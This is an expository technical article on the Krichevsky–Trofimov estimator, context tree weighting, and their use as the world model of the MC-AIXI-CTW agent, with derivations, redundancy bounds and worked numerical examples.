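# The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, context tree weighting and the MC-AIXI agent

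## The 1981 estimator: predicting a source with unknown probabilities

The Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator predicts the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. It adds one half to the count of each symbol, then divides each adjusted count by their total to get a probability. The information theorists Raphail Krichevsky and Victor Trofimov published it in 1981 in *The performance of universal encoding*.

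The KT estimator has since been used mostly as a component of other methods. In *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*, Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995) put a KT estimator at every node of a tree of recent contexts and averaged over all the models the tree can represent. This method is now known as context tree weighting (CTW). In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues used CTW as the world model of an artificial agent. Their program was the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent that no computer can run.

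The KT estimator solves a much smaller problem. A source emits independent bits, like tosses of a biased coin. Each bit is 1 with the same probability θ, which the predictor does not know. The question is how well the predictor can do compared with one that knows θ.

### Prediction and compression are one task

A predictor that gives a probability to each next bit also gives the whole sequence a probability P, the product of the probabilities it gave to the bits that actually came. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression technique, uses these probabilities to turn the sequence into a codeword. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each possible sequence, with widths equal to the sequences' probabilities. The codeword consists of enough binary digits to single out one interval. Halving the width requires one more digit, so the codeword needs about log₂(1/P) bits, and Willems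 and colleagues prove that it always needs fewer than log₂(1/P) + 2. The decoder can recover the sequence because, at each step, it already has the earlier bits and can compute the same probabilities as the encoder.

Any code in which no codeword begins another can also be converted into a predictor, by giving each sequence the probability 2^(−L), where L is the length of its codeword. This works because these probabilities add up to at most 1. Merhav and Feder (1998) call log₂(1/P) the ideal code length in their survey *Universal Prediction*. From here on, "code length" means this quantity, without the two bits of overhead.

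For a known θ, a sequence with a zeros and b ones has probability (1 − θ)ᵃθᵇ. Redundancy is the extra code length a predictor needs because it did not know θ in advance. It can be measured against the true θ, averaged over the sequences the source might emit, or against the θ that best fits the observed sequence, b/(a + b). Redundancy in the second sense is often called regret. The best-fitting θ is known only after the sequence ends, and it never gives a longer code than the true θ. A bound on regret therefore also bounds the average redundancy, and it holds for any sequence, including one that no random source produced.

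The obvious predictor uses raw frequencies. After a zeros and b ones, it predicts a 1 with probability b/(a + b). On the sequence 0110100, this fails at the second bit, because after one zero and no ones the predictor gives a 1 probability 0/1, and the next bit is a 1. The product of the predicted probabilities is then zero whatever bits follow, so the code length is infinite.

Laplace's rule of succession avoids the zero by adding one to each count, which gives (b + 1)/(a + b + 2). Laplace applied it to the sunrise, as the thesis *Minimax Optimal Bayes Mixtures for Memoryless Sources* recounts. After k sunrises and no failures, the probability of another is (k + 1)/(k + 2). Adding one and adding one half both amount to averaging over all possible values of θ, though the two numbers look arbitrary.

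Such a weighted average of the probabilities that many models give to the same sequence is called a mixture. Suppose there are ten candidate values of θ, each with weight 1/10. The mixture then gives any sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the best candidate gives it, so the mixture's code is at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, longer than the best candidate's, however long the sequence is.

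With a continuum of values, no single θ has positive weight, and the number of extra bits grows with the length n. After n bits, values of θ within roughly 1/√n of the best-fitting one give the data nearly as much probability as it does. A smooth set of weights puts a share of about 1/√n on that window, which adds about log₂ √n = (1/2) log₂ n bits. Most of the theory below is about making this estimate exact and working out what happens when the best θ is near 0 or 1.

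### Deriving the estimator

Krichevsky and Trofimov's paper surveys universal coding, the design of codes that work for every source in a class. It describes a trade-off between delay and redundancy, because a coder that waits for a longer block wastes fewer bits per symbol. It concludes that the loss from making a code universal is "acceptably small". Earlier work had already shown that universal coding was possible. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Universal compression* describe a combinatorial code due to Fitingof that comes within about log₂ n bits of the entropy, the shortest possible average length, for every binary source without memory. According to the notes, Krichevsky proposed minimising the excess over the entropy directly.

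The KT estimator is the mixture over θ with weights from the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, whose density is 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))). The curve has the shape of a U, with most weight near 0 and 1. Averaging the sequence's probability over it gives

P(a, b) = ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)ᵃθᵇ · 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))) dθ = Γ(a + 1/2) Γ(b + 1/2) / (π Γ(a + b + 1)).

Here Γ is the Gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions and satisfies Γ(x + 1) = xΓ(x). That identity yields the sequential rule. One more 1 turns Γ(b + 1/2) into (b + 1/2)Γ(b + 1/2) and Γ(a + b + 1) into (a + b + 1)Γ(a + b + 1), and everything else cancels:

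probability that the next bit is 1 = (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1).

So a program needs two counters and one division, and never evaluates the integral. For whole-number counts, the block probability is also simply the product of the first a odd numbers times the product of the first b odd numbers, divided by 2ⁿn!, where n = a + b.

On 0110100 the rule gives the seven bits the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 3/8, 1/2, 5/12 and 1/2. Their product is 5/2048, a code length of 8.68 bits. The best fixed parameter, θ = 3/7, gives 6.90 bits, so the redundancy is 1.78 bits. Laplace's rule gives 1/280, or 8.13 bits, and wins. (Seven bits of storage would beat both. Universal codes earn their keep on longer sequences.)

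Why the U-shaped weights, then, if flat ones do better here? Laplace's rule is the mixture with uniform weights, and an approximation in the MIT notes makes the comparison easy. Let w(θ) be the density of the weights. For a long sequence whose share of ones, p, is not too close to 0 or 1, the redundancy against the best-fitting parameter is about

(1/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂( 1 / (w(p)√(p(1 − p))) ).

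Only the last term depends on the data. The Beta(1/2, 1/2) density is the one that makes it constant, so the KT estimator's extra code length is about the same whatever the share of ones. Statisticians call this choice of weights the Jeffreys prior and value it because it leads to the same predictions whether one describes the coin by θ or by, say, √θ. Uniform weights lack this invariance. They give a shorter code than the KT estimator when ones make up between about 11 and 89 per cent of the sequence, and a longer one outside that range.

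| Sequence | Best fixed θ (bits) | KT (bits) | Laplace (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0110100 | 6.90 | 8.68 | 8.13 |
| 500 zeros, 500 ones | 1,000 | 1,005.31 | 1,004.66 |
| 990 zeros, 10 ones | 80.79 | 86.11 | 87.77 |
| 1,000 identical bits | 0 | 5.81 | 9.97 |

Laplace's rule gains at most about two thirds of a bit over the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, on a long, evenly split sequence, but it can lose much more on other sequences.

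For an alphabet of k symbols, the Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1/2 replaces the Beta distribution. The next symbol is i with probability (nᵢ + 1/2)/(n + k/2), where nᵢ counts the earlier occurrences of i. The halves add up when k is large. A byte has 256 possible values, so they amount to 128 imaginary observations, and after a hundred copies of the same byte the rule gives another copy a probability of only 0.44.

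### A bound for every sequence

The central guarantee, in the form that Willems and colleagues give it, says that for every binary sequence of length n ≥ 1 and every θ, the KT code is longer than the code for that θ by at most

(1/2) log₂ n + 1 bits.

The inequality contains no unspecified constants and does not require n to be large. For 0110100 it allows 2.40 bits, against the actual 1.78.

The proof is short. Divide P(a, b) by the probability under the best-fitting θ, multiply by √n, and call the result A(a, b). The bound is equivalent to the claim that A never falls below 1/2. For a single bit A is exactly 1/2, since KT gives that bit probability 1/2 and the best θ gives it 1. It remains to show that A cannot shrink when another symbol arrives. Adding a zero multiplies A by

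[aᵃ(a + 1/2)/(a + 1)ᵃ⁺¹] × [(n + 1)/n]ⁿ⁺¹ᐟ².

The first bracket decreases towards 1/e as a grows, and the second decreases towards e as n grows. Each stays above its limit, so their product is at least 1. The same argument, with a and b exchanged, applies when the next bit is a one. Any sequence can be built from a single bit by such steps, so the claim follows. Willems and colleagues also bound A from above by √(2/π), so the redundancy against the best-fitting θ lies between (1/2) log₂ n + 0.33 and (1/2) log₂ n + 1.

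Laplace's rule has no bound of this form. On n identical bits, its successive probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, whose product is 1/(n + 1). The best θ gives this sequence probability 1, so the redundancy is log₂(n + 1). This is about twice the leading term of the KT bound, and the gap between the redundancy and the bound grows without limit.

The MIT notes give Laplace's rule the same leading term as KT, while *Sequential prediction under log-loss with side information* (2021) gives the larger term log n. The results are consistent because the notes assume a θ not too close to 0 or 1, whereas the larger term also covers constant and nearly constant sequences. Such sequences are common for a predictor that sorts its data by context, as CTW does, because in many contexts the next bit is always the same.

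### What "asymptotically optimal" means

For each length n, the minimax value is the smallest worst-case redundancy that any predictor can achieve. *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* (Boucheron, Garivier and Gassiat, 2008) gives its exact asymptotics for k symbols. The minimax value is asymptotically ((k − 1)/2) log₂ n plus a constant, whether one averages over the output of the worst source or takes the worst single sequence. The KT estimator has the same leading term, and "asymptotically optimal" means only that its worst-case redundancy exceeds the minimax value by an amount that stays bounded as n grows.

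The claim concerns only the worst case. A predictor that assumes θ = 0.3 has no redundancy if that is correct, but its redundancy grows in proportion to n if θ is 0.6. In the binary case, the minimax regret is about (1/2) log₂(πn/2). Bondaschi and Gastpar (2022) prove in *Alpha-NML Universal Predictors* that KT does worst on constant sequences, by showing that its regret is a convex, symmetric function of the share of ones and is therefore largest at the two ends. KT's regret on those sequences is about (1/2) log₂(πn), so the bounded difference from the minimax is half a bit. With k symbols, the difference is (k − 1)/2 bits, or 127.5 bits for bytes.

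Half a bit is negligible in a long file but a noticeable share of the total for short sequences. Bondaschi and Gastpar computed the regret numerically for 10, 50 and 100 bits and found that the relative excess shrinks very slowly, from about 13 per cent at 10 bits to 11 per cent at 100.

Normalised maximum likelihood (NML) is the predictor that reaches the minimax value. It gives each sequence a probability proportional to the sequence's probability under the θ that fits it best. Its distributions for different lengths are not consistent with one another, so the coder must know n before the first bit arrives. KT does not require n in advance, which largely explains why people accept the extra half bit.

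### Later corrections

Several authors have removed the excess by changing the weights near the ends. A rule that adds β to each count uses about β log₂ n bits on a constant binary sequence, so lowering β from one half by 1/(2 log₂ n) saves half a bit there. For a sequence of a thousand bits, that means adding about 0.45 to each count. Xie and Barron (2000), in *Asymptotic minimax regret for data compression, gambling, and prediction*, asked how to reach the best constant and did so with a modified mixture. Watanabe, Roos and Myllymäki (2013), in *Achievability of Asymptotic Minimax Regret in Online and Batch Prediction*, reached it more simply, with a Dirichlet distribution whose parameter depends on n. Both methods require knowing the length in advance. So does the family that Bondaschi and Gastpar propose, which runs from KT at α = 1 to NML as α goes to infinity and divides KT's excess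 by α.

Other modifications change the problem. When the symbol probabilities are known to lie within certain limits, *Sequential Universal Modeling for Non-Binary Sequences with Constrained Distributions* (Drmota, Shamir and Szpankowski) multiplies the KT probability by a correction factor that accounts for the limits and equals 1 when there are none. *Minimax Optimal Bayes Mixtures for Memoryless Sources* reports that the best Dirichlet parameter is 1/3 when the alphabet is large compared with the sample. Hutter (2013) lets the total of the added counts depend on how many distinct symbols have appeared so far. Symbols that never occur then add nothing to the redundancy, and the redundancy of a constant sequence does not grow with n. The minimax theorem allows this, since particular sequences can have low redundancy as long as others have the full amount.

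In *Optimal Weighting of Training Data in Adaptive Coding*, Reznik (2026) starts the KT counts from counts in training data, scaling them down more when the training data match the new source less closely. On ten English texts, this cut the redundancy of the plain KT code by up to 22.7 per cent.

The best-known correction came from Krichevsky himself. In *Laplace's law of succession and universal encoding*, Krichevskiy (1998; the same author, transliterated differently) studied the expected excess loss on the next symbol after m symbols, for the θ that makes this loss largest at that m. Adding one half is not asymptotically optimal by this measure, and adding 0.50922… is better.

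Bondaschi and Gastpar (2026), in *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing*, explain where the odd number comes from. Multiply the expected excess by m, using natural logarithms, and look at three ranges of θ:

- If θ is 0 or 1, the result is about β, the added constant.
- If θ is well inside the interval, the result is about 1/2 whatever β is.
- If θ is of order 1/m, so that the rarer symbol has occurred only a handful of times, the result follows a curve that depends on both β and the expected count.

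With β = 1/2, the first two cases give the same value, but the curve in the third rises slightly above it. Increasing β lowers the peak of that curve and raises the endpoint value, and the two are equal at β = 0.50922.

The 1981 rule still works for its original purpose. With θ fixed at one in a thousand, the hump occurs only once, when m is around a few thousand, so it adds a bounded amount to the total over a long sequence. Using 0.50922 throughout would be slightly worse, since a constant sequence would then take about 0.50922 log₂ n bits. As Bondaschi and Gastpar point out, Krichevskiy's constant is the best for single predictions only among rules that add a fixed number, and a more complicated rule does better. They also treat the cases in between, where the predictor has already seen some number of training sequences, each as long as the one it must now predict. The best constant then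 increases with the number of training sequences and approaches 0.50922.

None of these refinements removes the estimator's main limitation, which is that its predictions depend only on the counts of zeros and ones. For the 1,000-bit sequence 010101…, its code length is 1,005.31 bits, the same as for any other arrangement of 500 zeros and 500 ones. A predictor that kept separate counts for the bits following a 0 and the bits following a 1 would need about a dozen bits.

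## Context tree weighting, 1995: averaging over every tree of contexts

Keeping separate counts of the bits that follow a 0 and the bits that follow a 1 is enough to predict 010101…, but in other sequences each bit depends on the previous two bits, or the previous ten. A longer context captures more of this dependence but multiplies the number of parameters, and each parameter adds about (1/2) log₂ n bits to the code length. CTW averages over every way of choosing the context length instead of picking one.

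### Prediction suffix trees

A prediction suffix tree is a binary tree with one parameter at each leaf. To predict the next bit, one reads the past backwards from the most recent bit, taking one branch per bit, until one reaches a leaf, whose parameter is the probability that the next bit is 1. Some leaves can lie deeper than others, so the model can use a long context only where it helps.

Willems and colleagues use an example with three leaves, the contexts 00, 10 and 1, written in order of time with the most recent bit on the right. The next bit is 1 with probability 0.5 after 00, 0.3 after 10 and 0.1 after 1. The three contexts form a suffix set, which means that no string in the set ends with another and every long enough past ends with one of them, so exactly one leaf applies at each step. A model that always used two bits of context would need four parameters instead of three.

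If the right tree were known, a separate KT estimator at each leaf could predict the bits that follow that leaf's context, because those bits behave like tosses of one coin. Each leaf would keep its own counts of zeros and ones, and the probability of the whole sequence would be the product of the leaves' KT probabilities.

Earlier methods, beginning with Jorma Rissanen's 1983 algorithm, tried to find the right leaf. They collected counts for many contexts, used them to estimate which context the source was currently in, and predicted from that context's counts. These methods need a rule for deciding when the evidence justifies a longer context. Rissanen's rule had two adjustable parameters, and a later one by Weinberger, Lempel and Ziv had one. Willems and colleagues call these parameters artificial and say that they make no difference in the limit of long sequences but can matter a great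 deal at realistic lengths.

CTW began in May 1992, when Yuri Shtarkov, from Moscow, visited Frans Willems and Tjalling Tjalkens in Eindhoven. They started with Rissanen's algorithm and first observed that "weighting was a better principle than making decisions", according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Context-Tree Weighting Project*. Boris Ryabko had already proposed averaging over Markov models of different orders in 1984, but the known schemes were complicated to update from one symbol to the next, whereas the Eindhoven formula fits on one line.

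### The recursion

CTW stores its counts in a context tree, a full binary tree of fixed depth D. Each node s stands for a context of up to D bits and holds the number of zeros, aₛ, and the number of ones, bₛ, that have followed that context. The root stands for the empty context, so it counts every bit.

CTW keeps a KT estimator at every node of the context tree, as *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) states explicitly. Any node might be a leaf of the right model, so CTW needs a KT probability for each one. A single prediction suffix tree has KT estimators only at its leaves, and descriptions of CTW sometimes wrongly say the same of the context tree.

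Let P(aₛ, bₛ) be the KT probability of the bits that followed context s. The weighted probability W(s) is then

- W(s) = P(aₛ, bₛ), if s is at depth D;
- W(s) = (1/2) P(aₛ, bₛ) + (1/2) W(0s) W(1s), if s is higher up.

Here 0s and 1s are the two contexts that extend s one bit further into the past. In *Waiting and Weighting*, Willems motivates the second line with two possibilities. Either the bits at s come from one coin, in which case the KT probability suits them, or they mix two separate subsequences, in which case the product of the children's probabilities suits them. Averaging the two probabilities gives at least half the probability we would assign if we knew which possibility was true, so it adds at most one bit to the code length. The root's weighted probability is the probability that CTW gives to the whole sequence.

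On the 1,000-bit alternating sequence, where the KT estimator needed 1,005.31 bits, CTW needs about 11.6 if the bits before the sequence also alternate. The contexts 0 and 1 are each followed by 500 identical bits, which take 5.3 bits to encode, and averaging at the root adds one more bit. The result is the same for every D of at least 1. Below the first level, each context has only one extension that ever occurs, so the two probabilities being averaged are equal and averaging them adds no bits.

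### Why the root holds a mixture over all trees

The recursion never lists any trees, yet the root's value is exactly a weighted sum over all of them. The weights depend on a model cost, the number of bits in a simple description of the tree's shape. Visit the nodes from the root down, parents before children, and write 1 for an inner node and 0 for a leaf. For a leaf at depth D write nothing, since it could not branch anyway. A tree with |S| leaves has |S| − 1 inner nodes, so its cost is

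c(S) = |S| − 1 + (number of leaves above depth D).

With D = 3 the description of {00, 10, 1} is 11000, so the cost is 5 bits and the weight is 2⁻⁵.

The proof is by induction, starting from the deepest nodes. At depth D the only possible subtree is a bare leaf with description length 0, and W(s) is its KT probability. Now take a node s higher up and suppose that the claim holds for its two children, so each child's W is a sum over subtrees. The product of these sums is a sum over all pairs of one left and one right subtree, and each pair is exactly one way of continuing the tree below s. If the two subtrees have description lengths a and b, the pair's weight is 2^−(a+b). The factor 1/2 in the recursion adds one bit for the branching at s, which matches the 1 in the description. The remaining half goes to the tree that stops at s, whose description is a single 0.

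For D = 2 there are five trees. The bare root has weight 1/2. The other four, which are {0, 1}, {00, 10, 1}, {0, 01, 11} and {00, 10, 01, 11}, have weight 1/8 each. The weights add up to 1, as they do for every D.

Computing the mixture term by term would be impractical because the number of trees grows so quickly with depth. A tree of depth at most D + 1 is either a bare root or a root with two subtrees of depth at most D, so raising the maximum depth by one squares the number of trees and adds one. *Combining the Burrows Wheeler Transform and the Context-Tree Weighting Algorithm* (Willems, 2015) lists 26 trees for D = 3, 677 for D = 4, 458,330 for D = 5 and about 1.9 × 10⁴⁵ for D = 8.

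Each new bit changes only D + 1 nodes in CTW, because it affects only the counts of the contexts that precede it, which lie on one path from the root to depth D. Every node off that path keeps its counts and therefore its weighted probability. The program updates the path from the bottom up, reading the stored value of the child off the path at each step. Processing n bits creates at most n(D + 1) nodes and takes a number of operations proportional to n(D + 1), if one ignores the growing number of digits in exact probabilities.

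### The 1995 example in numbers

The sequence 0110100 from the previous section serves as an example, with 010 as the bits before it and D = 3. The context tree has 15 nodes, eight of them at depth 3. Two zeros followed the context 010, so the weighted probability at that node is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. A single bit followed each of 110, 100, 001, 101 and 011, so each of those nodes has 1/2. The contexts 000 and 111 never occurred, so their nodes have 1, the probability of an empty sequence. The weighted probabilities at the other seven nodes follow from these.

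| Context | Bits that followed it | KT probability | Product of children | Weighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 010 | 1/16 | 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/16 | 1/8 |
| 00 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 10 | 1/8 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 11 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0110 | 3/128 | 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16 | 11/256 |
| 1 | 100 | 1/16 | 3/16 × 1/2 = 3/32 | 5/64 |
| root | 0110100 | 5/2048 | 11/256 × 5/64 = 55/16384 | 95/32768 |

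The code length is log₂(32768/95) = 8.43 bits, compared with 8.68 for the KT estimator alone. The gain is only a quarter of a bit because seven bits provide little data to learn from.

The predictions already differ more than the code lengths. The sequence ends in 100, a context that has occurred once before, with a 1 after it. If the next bit is again a 1, the four nodes on the path 100, 00, 0 and the root change to 3/8, 3/8, 15/512 and 55/32768. Dividing the new root value by the old one gives the probability of a 1, 55/95 or about 0.58. The KT estimator, which has seen four zeros and three ones, gives 7/16, or about 0.44. (For the three-leaf source above, the correct value is 0.5.)

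### The redundancy theorem

Willems and colleagues prove that CTW does nearly as well as any prediction suffix tree of depth at most D, including one with the best parameters chosen in hindsight. For every such tree S, every setting of its parameters, every past and every sequence of n bits, the actual codeword exceeds the code length under that tree by less than

c(S) + |S| γ(n/|S|) + 2 bits,

where γ(z) = z for z below 1, and γ(z) = (1/2) log₂ z + 1 from there on.

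The three terms are the model, parameter and coding redundancies. Arithmetic coding accounts for the 2, as before. The model term follows from the mixture because the root's probability is at least the term for S, which is 2^(−c(S)) times the product of the KT probabilities at the leaves of S. Not knowing the tree therefore adds at most c(S) bits to the code length, the same number a sender would use to describe the tree before coding the sequence with it.

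The remaining extra code length comes from learning the parameters, and the KT bound applies to each leaf separately. A leaf with nₛ observed bits adds at most (1/2) log₂ nₛ + 1 bits. A leaf with none adds nothing, but the formula fails there because log₂ 0 is minus infinity. The function γ therefore equals the KT bound at every count from 1 upwards and 0 at 0, with a straight line between. Its curve is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards, so by Jensen's inequality the average of γ over the leaf counts is at most γ of the average count. The counts add up to n, so their average is n/|S|, and the leaves together add at most |S| γ(n/|S|) bits. The sum of the leaf bounds is thus largest when the bits are spread evenly over the leaves.

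For {00, 10, 1} and the seven bits of the example, the redundancy bound is 5 + 3γ(7/3) + 2, or 11.83 bits. The source with parameters 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 assigns the sequence a probability of 0.0059535, which corresponds to a code length of 7.39 bits. CTW's code length is 8.43 bits, which is 1.04 bits longer. The actual codeword has 10 digits.

| Source of the loss | Bound (bits) | In the example (bits) |
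|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the tree | 5 | −0.57 |
| Not knowing the parameters | 4.83 | 1.61 |
| Arithmetic coding | 2 | 1.57 |
| Total | 11.83 | 2.61 |

The negative entry is correct because the bound keeps one tree's term and drops the other 25, which together contribute more on so short a sequence. The true tree supplies only 2/95 of the root's probability, while the bare root, which is plain KT, supplies 40/95. A method that picked the tree with the largest term would pick the bare root here and need 9.68 bits, including one bit to describe the choice. Willems shows the same effect in a simulation, where the true tree often does not contribute the most early on and CTW follows whichever tree does. As the sequence grows, the true tree becomes the largest contributor.

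The bound is more informative for longer sequences. If the same source emits 10,000 bits and D is 8, the model term is still 5 bits, since none of the three leaves reaches depth 8, and the parameter term is 20.6 bits. A predictor with a KT estimator for each of the 256 eight-bit contexts has a parameter bound of 933 bits. CTW includes those contexts in its average too, but their parameter term enters its bound only if they improve the code.

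Rissanen proved in 1984 that, for long sequences, no method can generally do better on average than about (1/2) log₂ n bits per parameter. CTW reaches that rate, and its guarantee holds for individual sequences of any length. Willems and colleagues cite an example from Weinberger, Merhav and Feder in which estimating the current state fails to reach the rate on some sequences.

The depth D must still be chosen in advance. Willems later removed this limit with a version that still uses memory proportional to n and approaches the entropy of any stationary ergodic source, roughly one whose statistics do not drift and can be learned from a single long sequence. A more basic limit is that the models must be suffix trees. If the next bit depends only on the bit eight places back, a suffix tree must still branch on the seven bits in between, so it needs 256 leaves to express a rule with two parameters.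 The theorem still holds, but its bound includes a large penalty for a tree of that size.

### Large alphabets

The recursion extends easily from bits to text with k symbols, by giving each node k children and a k-symbol KT estimator. Begleiter and El-Yaniv (2006), in *Superior Guarantees for Sequential Prediction and Lossless Compression via Alphabet Decomposition*, describe this version's results as mediocre. A large part of the reason is that the KT rule adds 1/2 to the count of every symbol. With 128 symbols, this amounts to 64 imaginary observations at every node, though many nodes see only a handful of real ones. The extra code length from estimating the parameters at each leaf rises accordingly, from (1/2) log₂ n to 63.5 log₂ n bits in the leading term.

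The remedy is to split each symbol into a series of yes-or-no questions and give each question its own binary CTW predictor. Tjalkens, Shtarkov and Willems proposed a simple form of this in 1994, and Paul Volf developed it in a doctoral thesis. For the letters of "abracadabra", the first question might be whether the next letter is a. If not, the next question is whether it is b, then whether it is r, and finally whether it is c or d. The probability of a letter is the product of the probabilities of the answers that lead to it. The contexts still consist of whole letters, although each prediction is binary. Each estimator now adds one imaginary observation instead of 64, and a question that never arises adds nothing to the code length. Different questions can also use contexts of different lengths.

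Begleiter and El-Yaniv compared the two versions on 14 text files from the Calgary corpus, a standard compression benchmark, with contexts of up to five characters.

| Estimator at the nodes | CTW on 128 symbols (bits per character) | CTW on binary questions (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|
| KT | 2.80 | 2.18 |
| Good–Turing | 2.60 | 2.39 |

Good–Turing is an estimator designed for data in which many symbols are rare or unseen. Replacing KT with it improves the 128-symbol version, where KT ranked last of the four estimators compared, but worsens the binary version, where KT ranked first. The problem was therefore the use of KT on a large alphabet, and changing the estimator gave only about a third of the improvement that splitting the symbols did.

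The binary version in the table arranges its questions by Huffman's method, which puts frequent letters near the top so that they need few questions. Trees of questions drawn at random still averaged 2.29 bits, so the arrangement matters less than one might expect. Begleiter and El-Yaniv also prove a redundancy bound for the Huffman arrangement and show that, for long enough sequences, it is smaller than the known bound for ordinary CTW once the alphabet has at least 118 symbols. The experiments are stronger evidence for the binary version, because comparing two upper bounds does not prove that it does better on a given file.

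Huffman's method needs the letter frequencies of the whole sequence, which a predictor working symbol by symbol does not have. Using the bits of each symbol's own code avoids this problem. In the 2015 lecture, Willems describes using one context tree for the first bit, two for the second (one for each value of the first), four for the third, and so on. The Eindhoven group reported in 1997 that binary decomposition, combined with a modified estimator and weighting only at character boundaries, compressed one book in the Calgary corpus to 1.875 bits per character.

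## MC-AIXI-CTW, 2009 to 2011: CTW as an agent's world model

CTW predicts a sequence it cannot influence, but an agent's actions affect what it sees next, so the agent's predictions have to depend on what it is about to do. In each cycle, the MC-AIXI agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It tries to collect as much reward as it can in an environment it does not know at the start.

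Hutter's AIXI defines the best behaviour in this situation. In September 2009, Veness and colleagues first described a program that approximates AIXI, and they published the final version of their paper in January 2011. The program, MC-AIXI-CTW, predicts with CTW and plans with Monte Carlo search, which relies on random sampling.

### AIXI

Write aₜ for the action in cycle t, xₜ for the percept and rₜ for the reward in it. AIXI looks m cycles ahead and chooses the action

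arg max(aₜ) Σ(xₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(xₜ₊ₘ) (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) × Σ(ρ) 2^(−K(ρ)) ρ(x₁…xₜ₊ₘ | a₁…aₜ₊ₘ),

where the brackets after "max" and Σ show what each one ranges over.

The last sum is a mixture, like the one at the root of a context tree. Each ρ is a possible environment, a rule that assigns probabilities to percepts given the actions. The sum covers every computable environment (and, strictly, a few more). K(ρ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ρ, the length in bits of its shortest program, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. The alternating sums and maxima describe a planning procedure called expectimax. It starts from the last cycle, averages the total reward over the possible percepts, picks the action with the highest average, and works back to the present.

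According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. In some of those environments, another agent can get more reward.

No computer can evaluate the formula, because the mixture has infinitely many terms and no procedure can decide in general whether a program will ever produce its next output. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found that, with an infinite horizon and Hutter's original definition of value, no program can even produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's action. In that case, AIXI is not "only asymptotically computable", as Veness and colleagues call it, because running more programs for longer may never settle on the right action. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly equal value, which is hard to establish. The other is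 that the original definition assumes that the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter found that a converging program does exist if the definition is changed and the agent may accept any action within a small margin ε of the best.

### Replacing the mixture and the planner

Veness and colleagues replaced the mixture over programs with factored action-conditional CTW (FAC-CTW), a version of CTW for agents. Planning stays the same on paper, so the two formulas differ only at the end:

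- AIXI: arg max(aₜ) Σ(xₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(xₜ₊ₘ) (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) × Σ(ρ) 2^(−K(ρ)) ρ(x₁…xₜ₊ₘ | a₁…aₜ₊ₘ)
- MC-AIXI-CTW: arg max(aₜ) Σ(xₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(xₜ₊ₘ) (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) × Σ(M) 2^(−c(M)) P(x₁…xₜ₊ₘ | M, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ)

Here M is a set of prediction suffix trees of bounded depth, one for each bit of the percept, and c(M) is the sum of their model costs. P is the product of the KT probabilities at the leaves of these trees.

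Both sets of weights favour simple models, but they measure simplicity differently. K(ρ) allows any description that a computer can run, whereas c(M) counts only the bits that describe the shape of a tree. The rule "repeat the bit from eight places back" has a very short program, but c(M) is 511 bits for its 256-leaf suffix tree if the maximum depth is more than eight.

Expectimax is computable but far too slow. Its running time grows as the number of action–percept pairs to the power m. In the largest test, a version of Pacman, an action and a percept together take 26 bits, so a search four cycles deep would have to examine 2¹⁰⁴, or about 2 × 10³¹, encoded futures. The second new algorithm, ρUCT, instead samples a few hundred or a few thousand futures.

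It extends UCT, a Monte Carlo tree search that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006 and that had worked well in computer Go. UCT plans over the states of a known system. ρUCT uses the agent's whole history in place of the state and asks a learned model for the next percept. Each simulation starts from the present and moves down a search tree. Where the agent has a choice, ρUCT first tries each action once and then takes the action a with the largest value of

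(average reward after a, scaled to between 0 and 1) + C √(log T / Tₐ).

T is the number of earlier simulations that reached this point, and Tₐ is the number that took action a there. The second term is large for actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant C sets the term's weight. After each action, the search samples a percept from the model. When the simulation leaves the existing tree, ρUCT adds one new node and picks random actions until it reaches the horizon. It then updates the averages along the path. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. With a suitable C, the averages converge to the exact expectimax values as the number of simulations grows.

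### What happens to the KT counts

FAC-CTW updates the KT estimators only on percept bits. It adds action bits to the history as context but does not count them, because an agent does not need to predict its own actions. If action bits changed the counts, the trees would use data to learn the agent's habits.

The 1d-maze, the smallest test environment, has three bits per cycle: one for the action, one for an observation that never changes and one for the reward. Suppose the agent moves right, which is coded as 1. The program appends the 1 to the history. The first tree then predicts the observation bit from the latest 32 bits. When the real bit arrives, the program updates the counts at the 33 nodes on the path selected by those 32 bits and appends the new bit. The second tree predicts the reward bit from the latest 33 bits, which include the new observation. In general, the tree for the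 ith percept bit has depth D + i − 1, so every tree uses the same D bits of earlier history plus the part of the percept that has already arrived.

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) describes the first version of the agent, which had only one tree for all percept bits. The 2011 paper calls this design action-conditional CTW. The same recent bits can precede a reward bit at one moment and an observation bit at another, and a single tree mixes the counts for the two. Separate trees prevent this, and because the trees' description lengths add up, the mixture over all combinations of trees equals the product of the separate mixtures. Treating the whole percept as one symbol would also keep reward and observation bits separate, but the predictor could then no longer use the structure inside a percept. It would also make the KT estimator's large-alphabet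 problem extreme, since a 24-bit Pacman percept has 2²⁴ possible values and the half added to each count would total 8.4 million imaginary observations.

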